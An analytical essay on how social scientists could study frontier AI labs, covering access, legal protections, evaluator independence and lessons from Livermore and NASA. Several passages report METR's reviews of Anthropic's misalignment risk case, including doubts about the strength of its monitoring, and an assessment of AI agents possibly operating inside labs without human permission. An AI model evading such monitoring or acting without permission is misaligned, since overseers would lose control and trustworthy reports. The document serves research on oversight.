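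Many employees have good reasons to stay quiet. They may own valuable shares, and because only a few other companies do the same work, a reputation for indiscretion could make it hard to find another job. Some like their colleagues, or expect an outsider to treat them unfairly. When Field and colleagues invited 182 people to talk about their opinions and forecasts, only 25 accepted, and a smaller share might agree to describe a disputed launch.

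### How an anthropologist studied a nuclear weapons laboratory

Hugh Gusterson faced most of these obstacles at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designed the neutron bomb and the warhead for the MX missile. He had been an anti-nuclear activist in San Francisco until a Livermore scientist impressed him in a debate at a local high school. Three years later, in 1987, he moved to Livermore, according to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997) reports that he spent two and a half years on the research. He published it as *Nuclear Rites* in 1996.

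Gusterson had no security clearance and could not enter the classified areas where weapons were designed, so he studied the scientists mostly through life in town. He told the magazine Guernica that he went to church every Sunday, trying different ones, and joined the laboratory's singles' group and its basketball and baseball teams. He also interviewed scientists about their lives and work. Much of this took place outside the laboratory, so it depended less on management's permission than on whether individuals wanted to talk to him.

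This was enough to correct some stereotypes. According to the book's publisher, University of California Press, many of the scientists were Christians convinced their work was moral, and a number were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War. Gusterson also described how the laboratory turned newcomers into weapons scientists. Yee (1998), in a review also titled *Nuclear Rites*, explains that Gusterson treated the investigation required for a "Q" clearance as a rite of passage. Gusterson argued that nuclear tests also worked partly as rituals, because they gave designers standing among their colleagues and confidence that they could control the weapons.

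Gusterson, an anthropologist without a clearance, could not see the meetings in which Livermore's designers argued over a weapon, or the data they argued about. In the main dispute of the time, the laboratory said it had to keep testing because nobody could otherwise be sure that ageing weapons still worked. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, Gusterson recalls only one public dissenter inside the laboratory, the veteran designer Ray Kidder. Kidder told Congress in a report that experienced designers could keep the weapons reliable by using their judgement and remanufacturing old ones. Gusterson could record that almost everyone at Livermore disagreed with Kidder, and learn something about why, but he could not check whether the classified evidence supported their view.

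Someone who studied a frontier lab in the same way would have a similar gap in her evidence. She could learn what staff believe about catastrophe, whom they trust and what they think of colleagues who resign, but she would probably not see an ambiguous test result or the argument over it.

In a 1997 essay, *Studying Up Revisited*, Gusterson proposed that anthropologists of powerful institutions rely less on being present in one place and more on "polymorphous engagement", which means meeting people in several settings and combining those conversations with documents, news and other sources. AI researchers should be easier to study this way than weapons scientists were, since many of them post online, appear on podcasts and share houses or offices with people from other organizations. But they change jobs often, and much of their working life takes place on private message channels.

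### Six routes into an AI lab

A researcher can combine several routes, and each has a different gatekeeper.

| Route | What it can show | Who controls publication | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A job or residency inside | Meetings, drafts and habits as they happen | The company, usually through a contract | The researcher may adopt her colleagues' idea of what is normal |
| Negotiated outside access | Internal reports, unpublished results and conversations with staff | The outsider writes, but the company can often redact | The company chooses what to show, and the outsider wants to be invited back |
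| Interviews with current and former staff | Reasons and disagreements at several companies | The researcher, though participants may withdraw quotations | Volunteers may be unusual, and former staff may be resentful or out of date |
| Court records | Private messages and sworn testimony | Lawyers choose the exhibits, and a judge can seal them | Lawyers gather evidence to win a case, so other subjects are missing |
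| Whistleblowers | A specific problem, sometimes with documents | The whistleblower, or the authority that receives the report | One person's view of one problem may not be typical |
| Journalism | Recent disputes, often within days | Reporters and their editors | Conflict makes a better story than routine, and readers can't check anonymous sources |

A sociologist employed by a lab could attend meetings that someone in Gusterson's position would miss. Anthropic's study of how AI agents were changing its employees' jobs shows how much an insider can measure. But an employee who found that managers routinely dismiss test results would need permission from those managers, or their superiors, to publish. A visiting scholar paid by a university would face less pressure, although the company could still end the residency early.

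Court records are the best substitute for the documents that a presidential commission obtained from NASA. OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk sued the company in 2024, alleging that its leaders had abandoned its nonprofit mission. *Musk v. OpenAI* made public emails the founders exchanged between 2015 and 2018 about money, control and their fear of Google's lead in AI. The founders wrote these emails while making the decisions and probably didn't expect the public to read them, so the emails are better evidence of motives than a later interview.

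The case also produced testimony about the board's brief removal of the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, said in an October 2025 deposition that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo questioning Altman's honesty. He acknowledged that much of its evidence came from one other executive, Mira Murati. Someone who read only the memo might have thought that this evidence came from several independent sources.

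The lawsuit is less useful for studying how OpenAI tests models. The lawyers wanted to know whether the founders had broken a promise about the company's structure, so they had little reason to ask how staff chose the pass mark on a test for a dangerous capability. Readers of such records can also misunderstand ordinary office language, as members of the Challenger commission did with the word "waive". Court records are therefore most useful alongside interviews with people who can explain what a message meant. Researchers who study labs as critics may prefer this combination anyway, because it doesn't require a company's consent.

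### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, gives people who report dangers at frontier labs the most specific protection in the United States. The law, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the largest models from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Developers also may not use contracts to prevent such reports. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

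The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with the authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and brief officers and directors at least once a quarter. An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that the report contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

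SB 53's special protection applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects those who report suspected violations of the law to the authorities. The European Union's whistleblower directive, which also applies to breaches of the AI Act, covers more people, including contractors and former staff. It can also protect someone who goes public, for example after the authorities have failed to act.

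None of these laws gives an employee a general right to talk to a sociologist. SB 53 would not protect someone who described a launch meeting in a research interview, even if she could safely have reported the same facts to the attorney general. It also does little for an employee who feels that standards are gradually slipping but can't name a substantial danger or a broken rule. From 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymized annual summaries of employees' reports, which may at least show what kinds of concern reach the state.

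### What METR learned from Anthropic's private report

In the clearest recent test of negotiated access, three members of METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment. Anthropic made the argument in a risk report completed that August. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on the internal version of the report, which included material left out of the public version. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but it removed nothing, and its comments did not change any of the conclusions.

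Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

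The private material therefore did not overturn the verdict, but it changed how much the reviewers trusted one of the reasons for it, the monitoring. That could soon matter, because if a model is safe because it lacks certain abilities, the next model may have them, and safety would then depend more on monitoring. Someone who had read only the public version might have had more confidence in the monitoring than the reviewers did.

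Even so, the reviewers were reading a document that Anthropic had written, so they could compare the company's private account with its public one, but not with what its staff did every day. Anthropic has since given six METR employees company equipment, office space and access to internal tools, while keeping the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

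Outside researchers had more access in a separate METR project. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with researchers. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR controlled its own methods and conclusions.

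METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers which of them depended on the missing evidence. In the misalignment review, METR saw less, but Anthropic redacted nothing. These are only two cases, but a social scientist might face a similar choice between seeing more and publishing more.

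Small differences in wording also mattered. Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but it sounded more certain than the private version. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

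Researchers with access to staff also need skill in asking them questions. METR (2026), in an earlier review that covered the February 2026 risk report, criticized a survey that Anthropic had used to judge whether a model could automate research. The sample was small, the framing was poor and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. METR accepted that the risk was very low, partly because of evidence that emerged later, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. A competent survey researcher could have found these faults without knowing how to train a model.

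### When access makes a researcher dependent

Outside researchers who need a company's permission to study it have a reason to avoid annoying it. METR has been unusually open about this. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the danger that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating without human knowledge or permission. The report acknowledges that the need for good working relationships affected both the project's design and some of its judgement calls.

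Any company could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its private information. METR contested only some redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also dropped some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions. These choices are understandable, and METR stands by its findings. A reader commented under the summary that METR needed the relationship more than the companies needed the evaluation.

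A lone ethnographer would be in a weaker position than METR. If a company turns METR away, it can move its staff to another project, but a doctoral student could lose two years of fieldwork and perhaps her dissertation. Even if she wouldn't lie to keep her access, she might keep putting off an awkward question and never ask it.

Some critics think METR is already too close to the companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) points out that Anthropic can revoke METR's access, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. That may be true, but rules that strict could also exclude many of the few people with the relevant expertise.

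Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, makes a broader complaint about the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, many of which have received money from donors linked to effective altruism or employ former AI company staff. In a second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he finds gaps in the forum's independence standard. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and the standard cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of future access. These conditions could bias evaluators, but his examples do not show that any evaluator changed a conclusion because of them.

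Gusterson's career suggests that rules about money and employment would not be enough to keep researchers independent. He went from opposing nuclear weapons to regarding the scientists' work as "important and honorable", according to MIT News. He may have learned something his fellow activists had missed, or he may have grown fond of the people he played basketball with. Probably both happened, and an outsider would struggle to tell how much each changed his view. Field notes that record his views at the start, and what changed them, would help readers judge.

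Clear publication rights would address part of the problem. Before the study begins, the company and the researcher could agree in writing on what counts as a secret and how long the company has to request its removal. The researcher would keep the right to report that she had removed something and whether it affected her conclusions. METR had a version of this right in its November assessment, which helped readers, though they still had to take a great deal on trust. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of losing control of AI is too immature for anyone to develop safety standards from opaque judgements. A neutral referee who could see the disputed passages might stop a company from describing embarrassing facts as trade secrets.

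Independent funding would remove another source of pressure. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic said when it announced the arrangement that pooled or government money would be better. METR relies on donations, although AI companies have given it free access to models. University researchers can often fund their work through public grants or their salaries. But researchers with independent funding still need the labs to give them access.

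Barkett and colleagues therefore propose an outside body that does not depend on developers for access or funding. Their model is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of airlines and the aviation regulator and publishes its findings in full. A board with legal powers would not need to stay on good terms with developers to keep its access. However, accident investigators usually start work after something has gone wrong, and employees who would talk freely to an anthropologist might want a lawyer present when talking to an investigator.

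Studying several labs at once could help without new legislation. A team with an observer at each of four companies would not depend on any one of them, and could compare how they handled the same kind of test result. Pooling the findings would also make individual employees harder to identify. METR's pilot had some of these advantages but lost others by letting companies withdraw without announcing it and by avoiding comparisons between them. A research team could instead name the participating companies at the start and publish the date of any withdrawal.

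Such a team would be safer still if it began with work that needs no company's permission, such as interviewing former employees, reading court records and doing the kind of fieldwork Gusterson did in Livermore. The researchers would then have something to publish if a lab ended the visit, so they would be freer to ask awkward questions while they were inside.

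## Whether findings would change decisions in time

Even if a researcher gets into a lab, finds something new and keeps the right to publish it, the work reduces risk only if someone acts on the finding while it can still affect a dangerous model. The best precedent is the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, in which a sociologist's account of the Challenger disaster became part of the official explanation.

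### How sociology entered the Columbia report

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers asked for satellite images of the damage. Managers refused because they thought a foam strike would only mean repairs after landing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere 16 days later, hot gas got into the wing and destroyed the spacecraft, killing all seven astronauts.

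*NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) describes Vaughan's part in the Columbia investigation. Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who chaired the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, read her Challenger book two weeks after the accident and recommended it to his colleagues. She expected hostile questions when she went to Houston in April to testify, but staff asked her to sign their copies. The investigators already thought that NASA had normalized the foam strikes. They were also studying other faults from the same years that had led NASA to stop launches, so they were not just collecting cases that fitted her theory.

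Vaughan then joined the Board's staff. Gehman told her that history was "a scene setter, not a cause", so she offered to write a trial chapter showing how old budget decisions had affected engineers' judgements about risk. The Board accepted it, and 13 readers went through it line by line.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) argued that NASA came to accept foam strikes as it had accepted O-ring damage, because shuttles kept returning safely. NASA had a reassuring label, "in-family", for problems it had seen before. The introduction to the Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) gives NASA's culture as much weight as the foam in explaining the accident. According to the aviation journalist Graham Warwick, the Board made 29 recommendations and required NASA to carry out 15 of them before the next flight.

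The Board's investigators had reached much the same view as Vaughan before she joined them, using evidence she had not seen. The Board's agreement is still not fully independent support for her theory, since she wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents.

Vaughan's book had been available for seven years by then. At the public hearing, a Board member asked whether NASA had ever consulted her about it. Vaughan answered that many organizations had called, "but NASA never called". The Board member mentioned that a safety programme for nuclear submarines had used the book. A study of one AI company might likewise be more useful to its competitors, or to a regulator, than to the company itself.

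### Why the same faults came back

In 1986, long before Vaughan's book, the presidential commission on Challenger criticized NASA's schedule pressure, poor communication and "silent" safety system. NASA redesigned the booster joint, moved control of the shuttle programme to its headquarters and created a safety office there. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that this office never got the direct authority over safety that the commission had recommended. Each space centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director.

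Over the decade before the Columbia accident, the shuttle programme lost 40% of its purchasing power. NASA cut staff and handed more work, including some safety oversight, to contractors. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that one person held at least three safety jobs. Safety representatives, who had been absent from the Challenger teleconference, attended the meetings about Columbia's foam strike but only listened and agreed.

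The Board explained this kind of relapse in general terms. After a public failure, an organization spends heavily on safety, which takes money and attention from its other goals. As the crisis fades, outside pressure pushes it back towards those goals, and people forget why they made the changes. An AI company that strengthens its launch reviews after a scandal could relapse in the same way, so a researcher should return a year or two later to check which changes remain.

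NASA's response to the Columbia report shows how an organization can accept a finding and still weaken the remedy. NASA's chief promised to "fully comply". At a retreat for senior staff that October, another administrator said that headquarters was looking into what it would mean to "legally comply". Vaughan had proposed placing sociologists and anthropologists throughout the agency and replacing them every year, before they got used to its ways. The manager of the space station programme liked the idea and worked out a plan with her. Meanwhile, headquarters had asked for bids on an agency-wide culture study, allowing about a month for proposals and six months for the first evidence of change. In February 2004 the station manager dropped the planned ethnography because its results might conflict with the larger study.

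The consulting firm BST won that work. Its survey, published in *Assessment and Plan for Organizational Culture Change at NASA*, found pockets of the agency where managers seemed to discourage people from raising problems, CBS News reported. Six months after NASA hired the firm, BST's chairman told reporters he had seen "a definite improvement", according to *Outside Firm Says NASA's Culture is Improving*. But he was judging his own firm's programme, and employees who know their managers want better answers may give them even if the culture hasn't improved.

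NASA also made changes that did not depend on attitudes. Its return-to-flight plan describes a new Engineering and Safety Center that could call on technical experts from across the country. The shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew before it retired in 2011. That is encouraging but weak evidence that the changes worked, because the shuttle had flown 87 times between the two accidents with the old faults still in place.

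### Who could act on a finding about an AI lab

Company leaders could act fastest. About a week after the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised that behavioural problems could block a launch. But leaders may prefer findings that put the fault elsewhere. After Vaughan explained the Columbia report to NASA's senior officials, two asked whether the answer was to replace engineers who had a certain personality type. Members of a congressional committee asked her about criminal charges, and one became angry when she said Congress's budgets had contributed to the accident. An AI executive might likewise accept a finding about nervous junior staff more easily than one about a launch date the executive had set.

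A company's board has more reason to want the second kind of finding, because directors depend on summaries much as NASA's top reviewers did. Directors could commission a study, order managers to cooperate and set a date for a written reply. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could ask that its outside reviews cover how staff reach decisions.

Evaluators such as METR could add organizational questions to their existing reviews, though they would have to develop many of the questions themselves. Ziosi and colleagues kept their list of open problems manageable by leaving out communication, monitoring and reporting, which are much of what a sociologist would study.

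Insurers might also use this research, though that is a more distant possibility. In American nuclear power, an insurer owned by the utilities bases its premiums partly on an industry body's ratings of how well plants are run. An AI insurer could do something similar for ordinary accidents. It would have less reason to price catastrophic risk accurately, because the losses could far exceed the most it would have to pay.

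Regulators in Europe already have a place for such findings. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Developers of the most capable models promise to promote "a healthy risk culture", and the Code lists examples of what this might look like:

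- Leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff.
- Staff can challenge decisions about risk.
- People who assess risks have enough independence, and their incentives do not encourage excessive risk-taking.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report.

These are examples, so a company does not have to meet every one. Signatories must also review their safety frameworks at least once a year while a model is on the market, and record any failure to follow them and the reason. A fieldworker could contribute to that review by tracing what happened to the last ten objections that staff raised, which would be harder to manipulate than a survey about how comfortable they feel.

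The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government, also held workshops on human and organizational factors in AI risk. Their *Safety in Context* (2025) summarizes a session from June 2024. It reports individual speakers' views and reaches no joint conclusions. Most of the speakers discussed organizations that use AI, such as hospitals and call centres.

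Some of their points apply to developers too. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School said that people keep quiet about safety because of hierarchy or fear of looking incompetent or negative. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warned that rewarding staff for having no accidents can teach them not to report any. A regulator that treated few internal complaints as a sign of good culture could make the same mistake. Melissa Valentine of Stanford described a study in which automation left fewer people with enough experience to know when to step in. That could become a problem at labs where AI agents do much of the research.

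### Whether technical researchers would accept the evidence

A finding about a launch process will probably need support from the engineers who run it, many of whom have little experience with interviews or fieldwork. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. They asked about "human research", meaning any study that collects data directly from people, and how far various obstacles had kept respondents from doing it. The last three columns give average ratings from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact).

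| Main area | Surveyed | Interviewed | Lack of funding | Unsure how to do it | Doubts that it is useful or robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 32 | 6 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Sociotechnical | 26 | 5 | 2.2 | 0.87 | 1.1 |
| Governance | 25 | 4 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Normative (philosophy and ethics) | 10 | 2 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

Technical researchers were no more likely than sociotechnical ones to say that doubts about its value had held them back, but they were much less sure how to do it. Across all four groups, lack of time was the biggest obstacle, with an average of 2.6.

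Respondents also rated methods for dealing with four risks: programmers losing their skills, languages dying out, biased decisions and human extinction. For serious risks that already exist, sociotechnical researchers rated human research 0.74 points above other methods on a five-point scale. The preference was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers and 0.24 points smaller among governance researchers, although the governance difference could be due to chance. It was also 0.33 points smaller for future risks. Together, these estimates imply that technical researchers would be close to indifferent when it comes to studying extinction, rating human research only about 0.1 points above other methods.

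Bo and colleagues conclude that technical researchers undervalue human research. Their data show that the groups differ, but not which is right. They recruited mainly through one conference that brings the fields together, so people with no interest in human research may be missing from the sample. Only seven respondents worked in industry.

The paper mostly concerns harm to people who use AI, so it is only indirect evidence about studies of developers. The closest it came to such a study was a proposal to interview teams that had deployed powerful AI about times when it behaved worryingly, and the paper doesn't report a separate result for that proposal. An engineer who distrusts a study of ten chatbot users might still trust ten colleagues' accounts of how they approved a model.

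One technical researcher told Bo and colleagues that qualitative evidence was perhaps "easier to manipulate" than numbers. The engineers worried about the shuttle Columbia faced a similar attitude. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers accepted a well-placed expert's word but wanted data from lower-status staff, who could have got it only from images they had been refused. An ethnographer at an AI company would also have low status and few numbers. She could improve her chances of being heard by counting some of what she sees, such as how many of the testers' warnings reach the final summary for executives.

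### Two years of fieldwork and a new model every month or two

In late 2026 OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra one to two months after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, a year of fieldwork would span six to twelve releases before the researcher had written anything up. Many of these would be minor updates, but a finding about how the company tested one model would still be out of date by the time it was published. Vaughan spent ten years on her Challenger book, and Spencer Kaplan has yet to publish his main findings.

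The Columbia investigation shows that applying a theory can be much faster than developing one. The Board published its report less than seven months after the accident. It had about 120 staff and the authority to question people, and it could start from concepts that Vaughan had already worked out. A researcher entering an AI lab today could start from the same concepts. She could check whether warnings drop out of summaries as the summaries move up the lab's hierarchy, without first having to discover that this can happen.

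Other projects have been quicker. METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took eleven weeks, and the researcher who observed the university chatbot team spent twelve weeks there. A small team could follow one release from the first test to the launch, interview everyone involved within days and give the company a short memo before the next release. Language models could help sort the notes, as Claude did for Field and colleagues' interviews.

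However, a researcher who stays for only six weeks sees people on their best behaviour and may not learn which complaints are routine. After the Columbia disaster, NASA wanted quick results, so it turned to a staff survey instead of the ethnographers. A reasonable compromise would be a long stay with a memo every month or two, so that the company could correct obvious problems while the researcher kept looking for less obvious ones.

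A slow study could still be useful if it examined organizational habits that outlast any one model. The same organizational weaknesses at NASA contributed to the Challenger and Columbia accidents, 17 years apart, despite new managers and several reorganizations. If an AI company requires worried testers to prove that a model is dangerous, it will probably do the same for the next ten models.

Habits at AI labs may not last as long as NASA's did. Anthropic substantially rewrote its safety framework in 2026, and its AI agents already work far more hours than its employees. If agents start writing the summaries that executives read, findings about how people write them will lose some of their value. Findings about who has the authority to stop a launch, and what evidence they need, will probably stay useful longest, because a company must still decide both when software does most of the work.

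A finding might also be used only after something goes wrong. Kroll and colleagues quote the aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood". An unused study of an AI lab could still help investigators after a serious but survivable accident, as Vaughan's book did, but it would be worth much less if the first serious accident were the catastrophe.

### A worked estimate with invented numbers

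We can see how much access, a new finding and timely use each matter by multiplying their probabilities together, then multiplying the result by the effect on risk. All the numbers in the table below are invented. Suppose that one company has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe over the next few years, and that a finding about its launch process would, if the company used it, remove one-hundredth of that risk, or 100 chances in a million. The same researcher could instead help improve a test for dangerous capabilities, which is more likely to succeed but would remove only 20 chances in a million.

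| Project | Access | New finding | Timely use | Effect if used (per million) | Expected effect (per million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork with no prior agreement | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 100 | 1 |
| Fieldwork with access secured | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 100 | 4.5 |
| Fieldwork with a promise to respond, but access still uncertain | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 5 |
| Fieldwork with both | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 22.5 |
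| A better capability test | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 20 | 3.6 |

Without either access or a promise to respond, fieldwork ranks last, and Vael Gates's advice to do something else looks right. With one of the two, fieldwork is worth slightly more than the capability test. With both, it is worth about six times as much as the test.

Of the three chances, the chance that findings are used in time has the most room to improve. Making it certain would multiply the value of the first project by ten, compared with five for guaranteed access and two for a guaranteed finding. A researcher with a month to prepare might therefore do better to find a board member who will demand a written reply than to refine her interview questions.

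The effect on risk is the hardest number to estimate, and it could reverse the ranking again. Fieldwork with both agreements beats the capability test only if a finding the company used would remove at least 16 chances in a million, or about 0.16% of the company's risk. With no agreements, the finding would have to remove 360 in a million, or nearly 4% of that risk. Nobody has measured how much a better launch review reduces the chance of a catastrophe, so reasonable people could put the true figure on either side of these thresholds.

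The factors also affect one another. A company that invites a sociologist in and promises to respond is probably more careful than its competitors, so it may have less risk to remove. The companies that most need the study may refuse it or accept it only for show. Vaughan turned down a request to help NASA partly because she suspected it might want her name more than her advice. If executives used a researcher's presence to reassure a regulator and changed nothing, the study could increase the risk, making the true entry in the last column negative.
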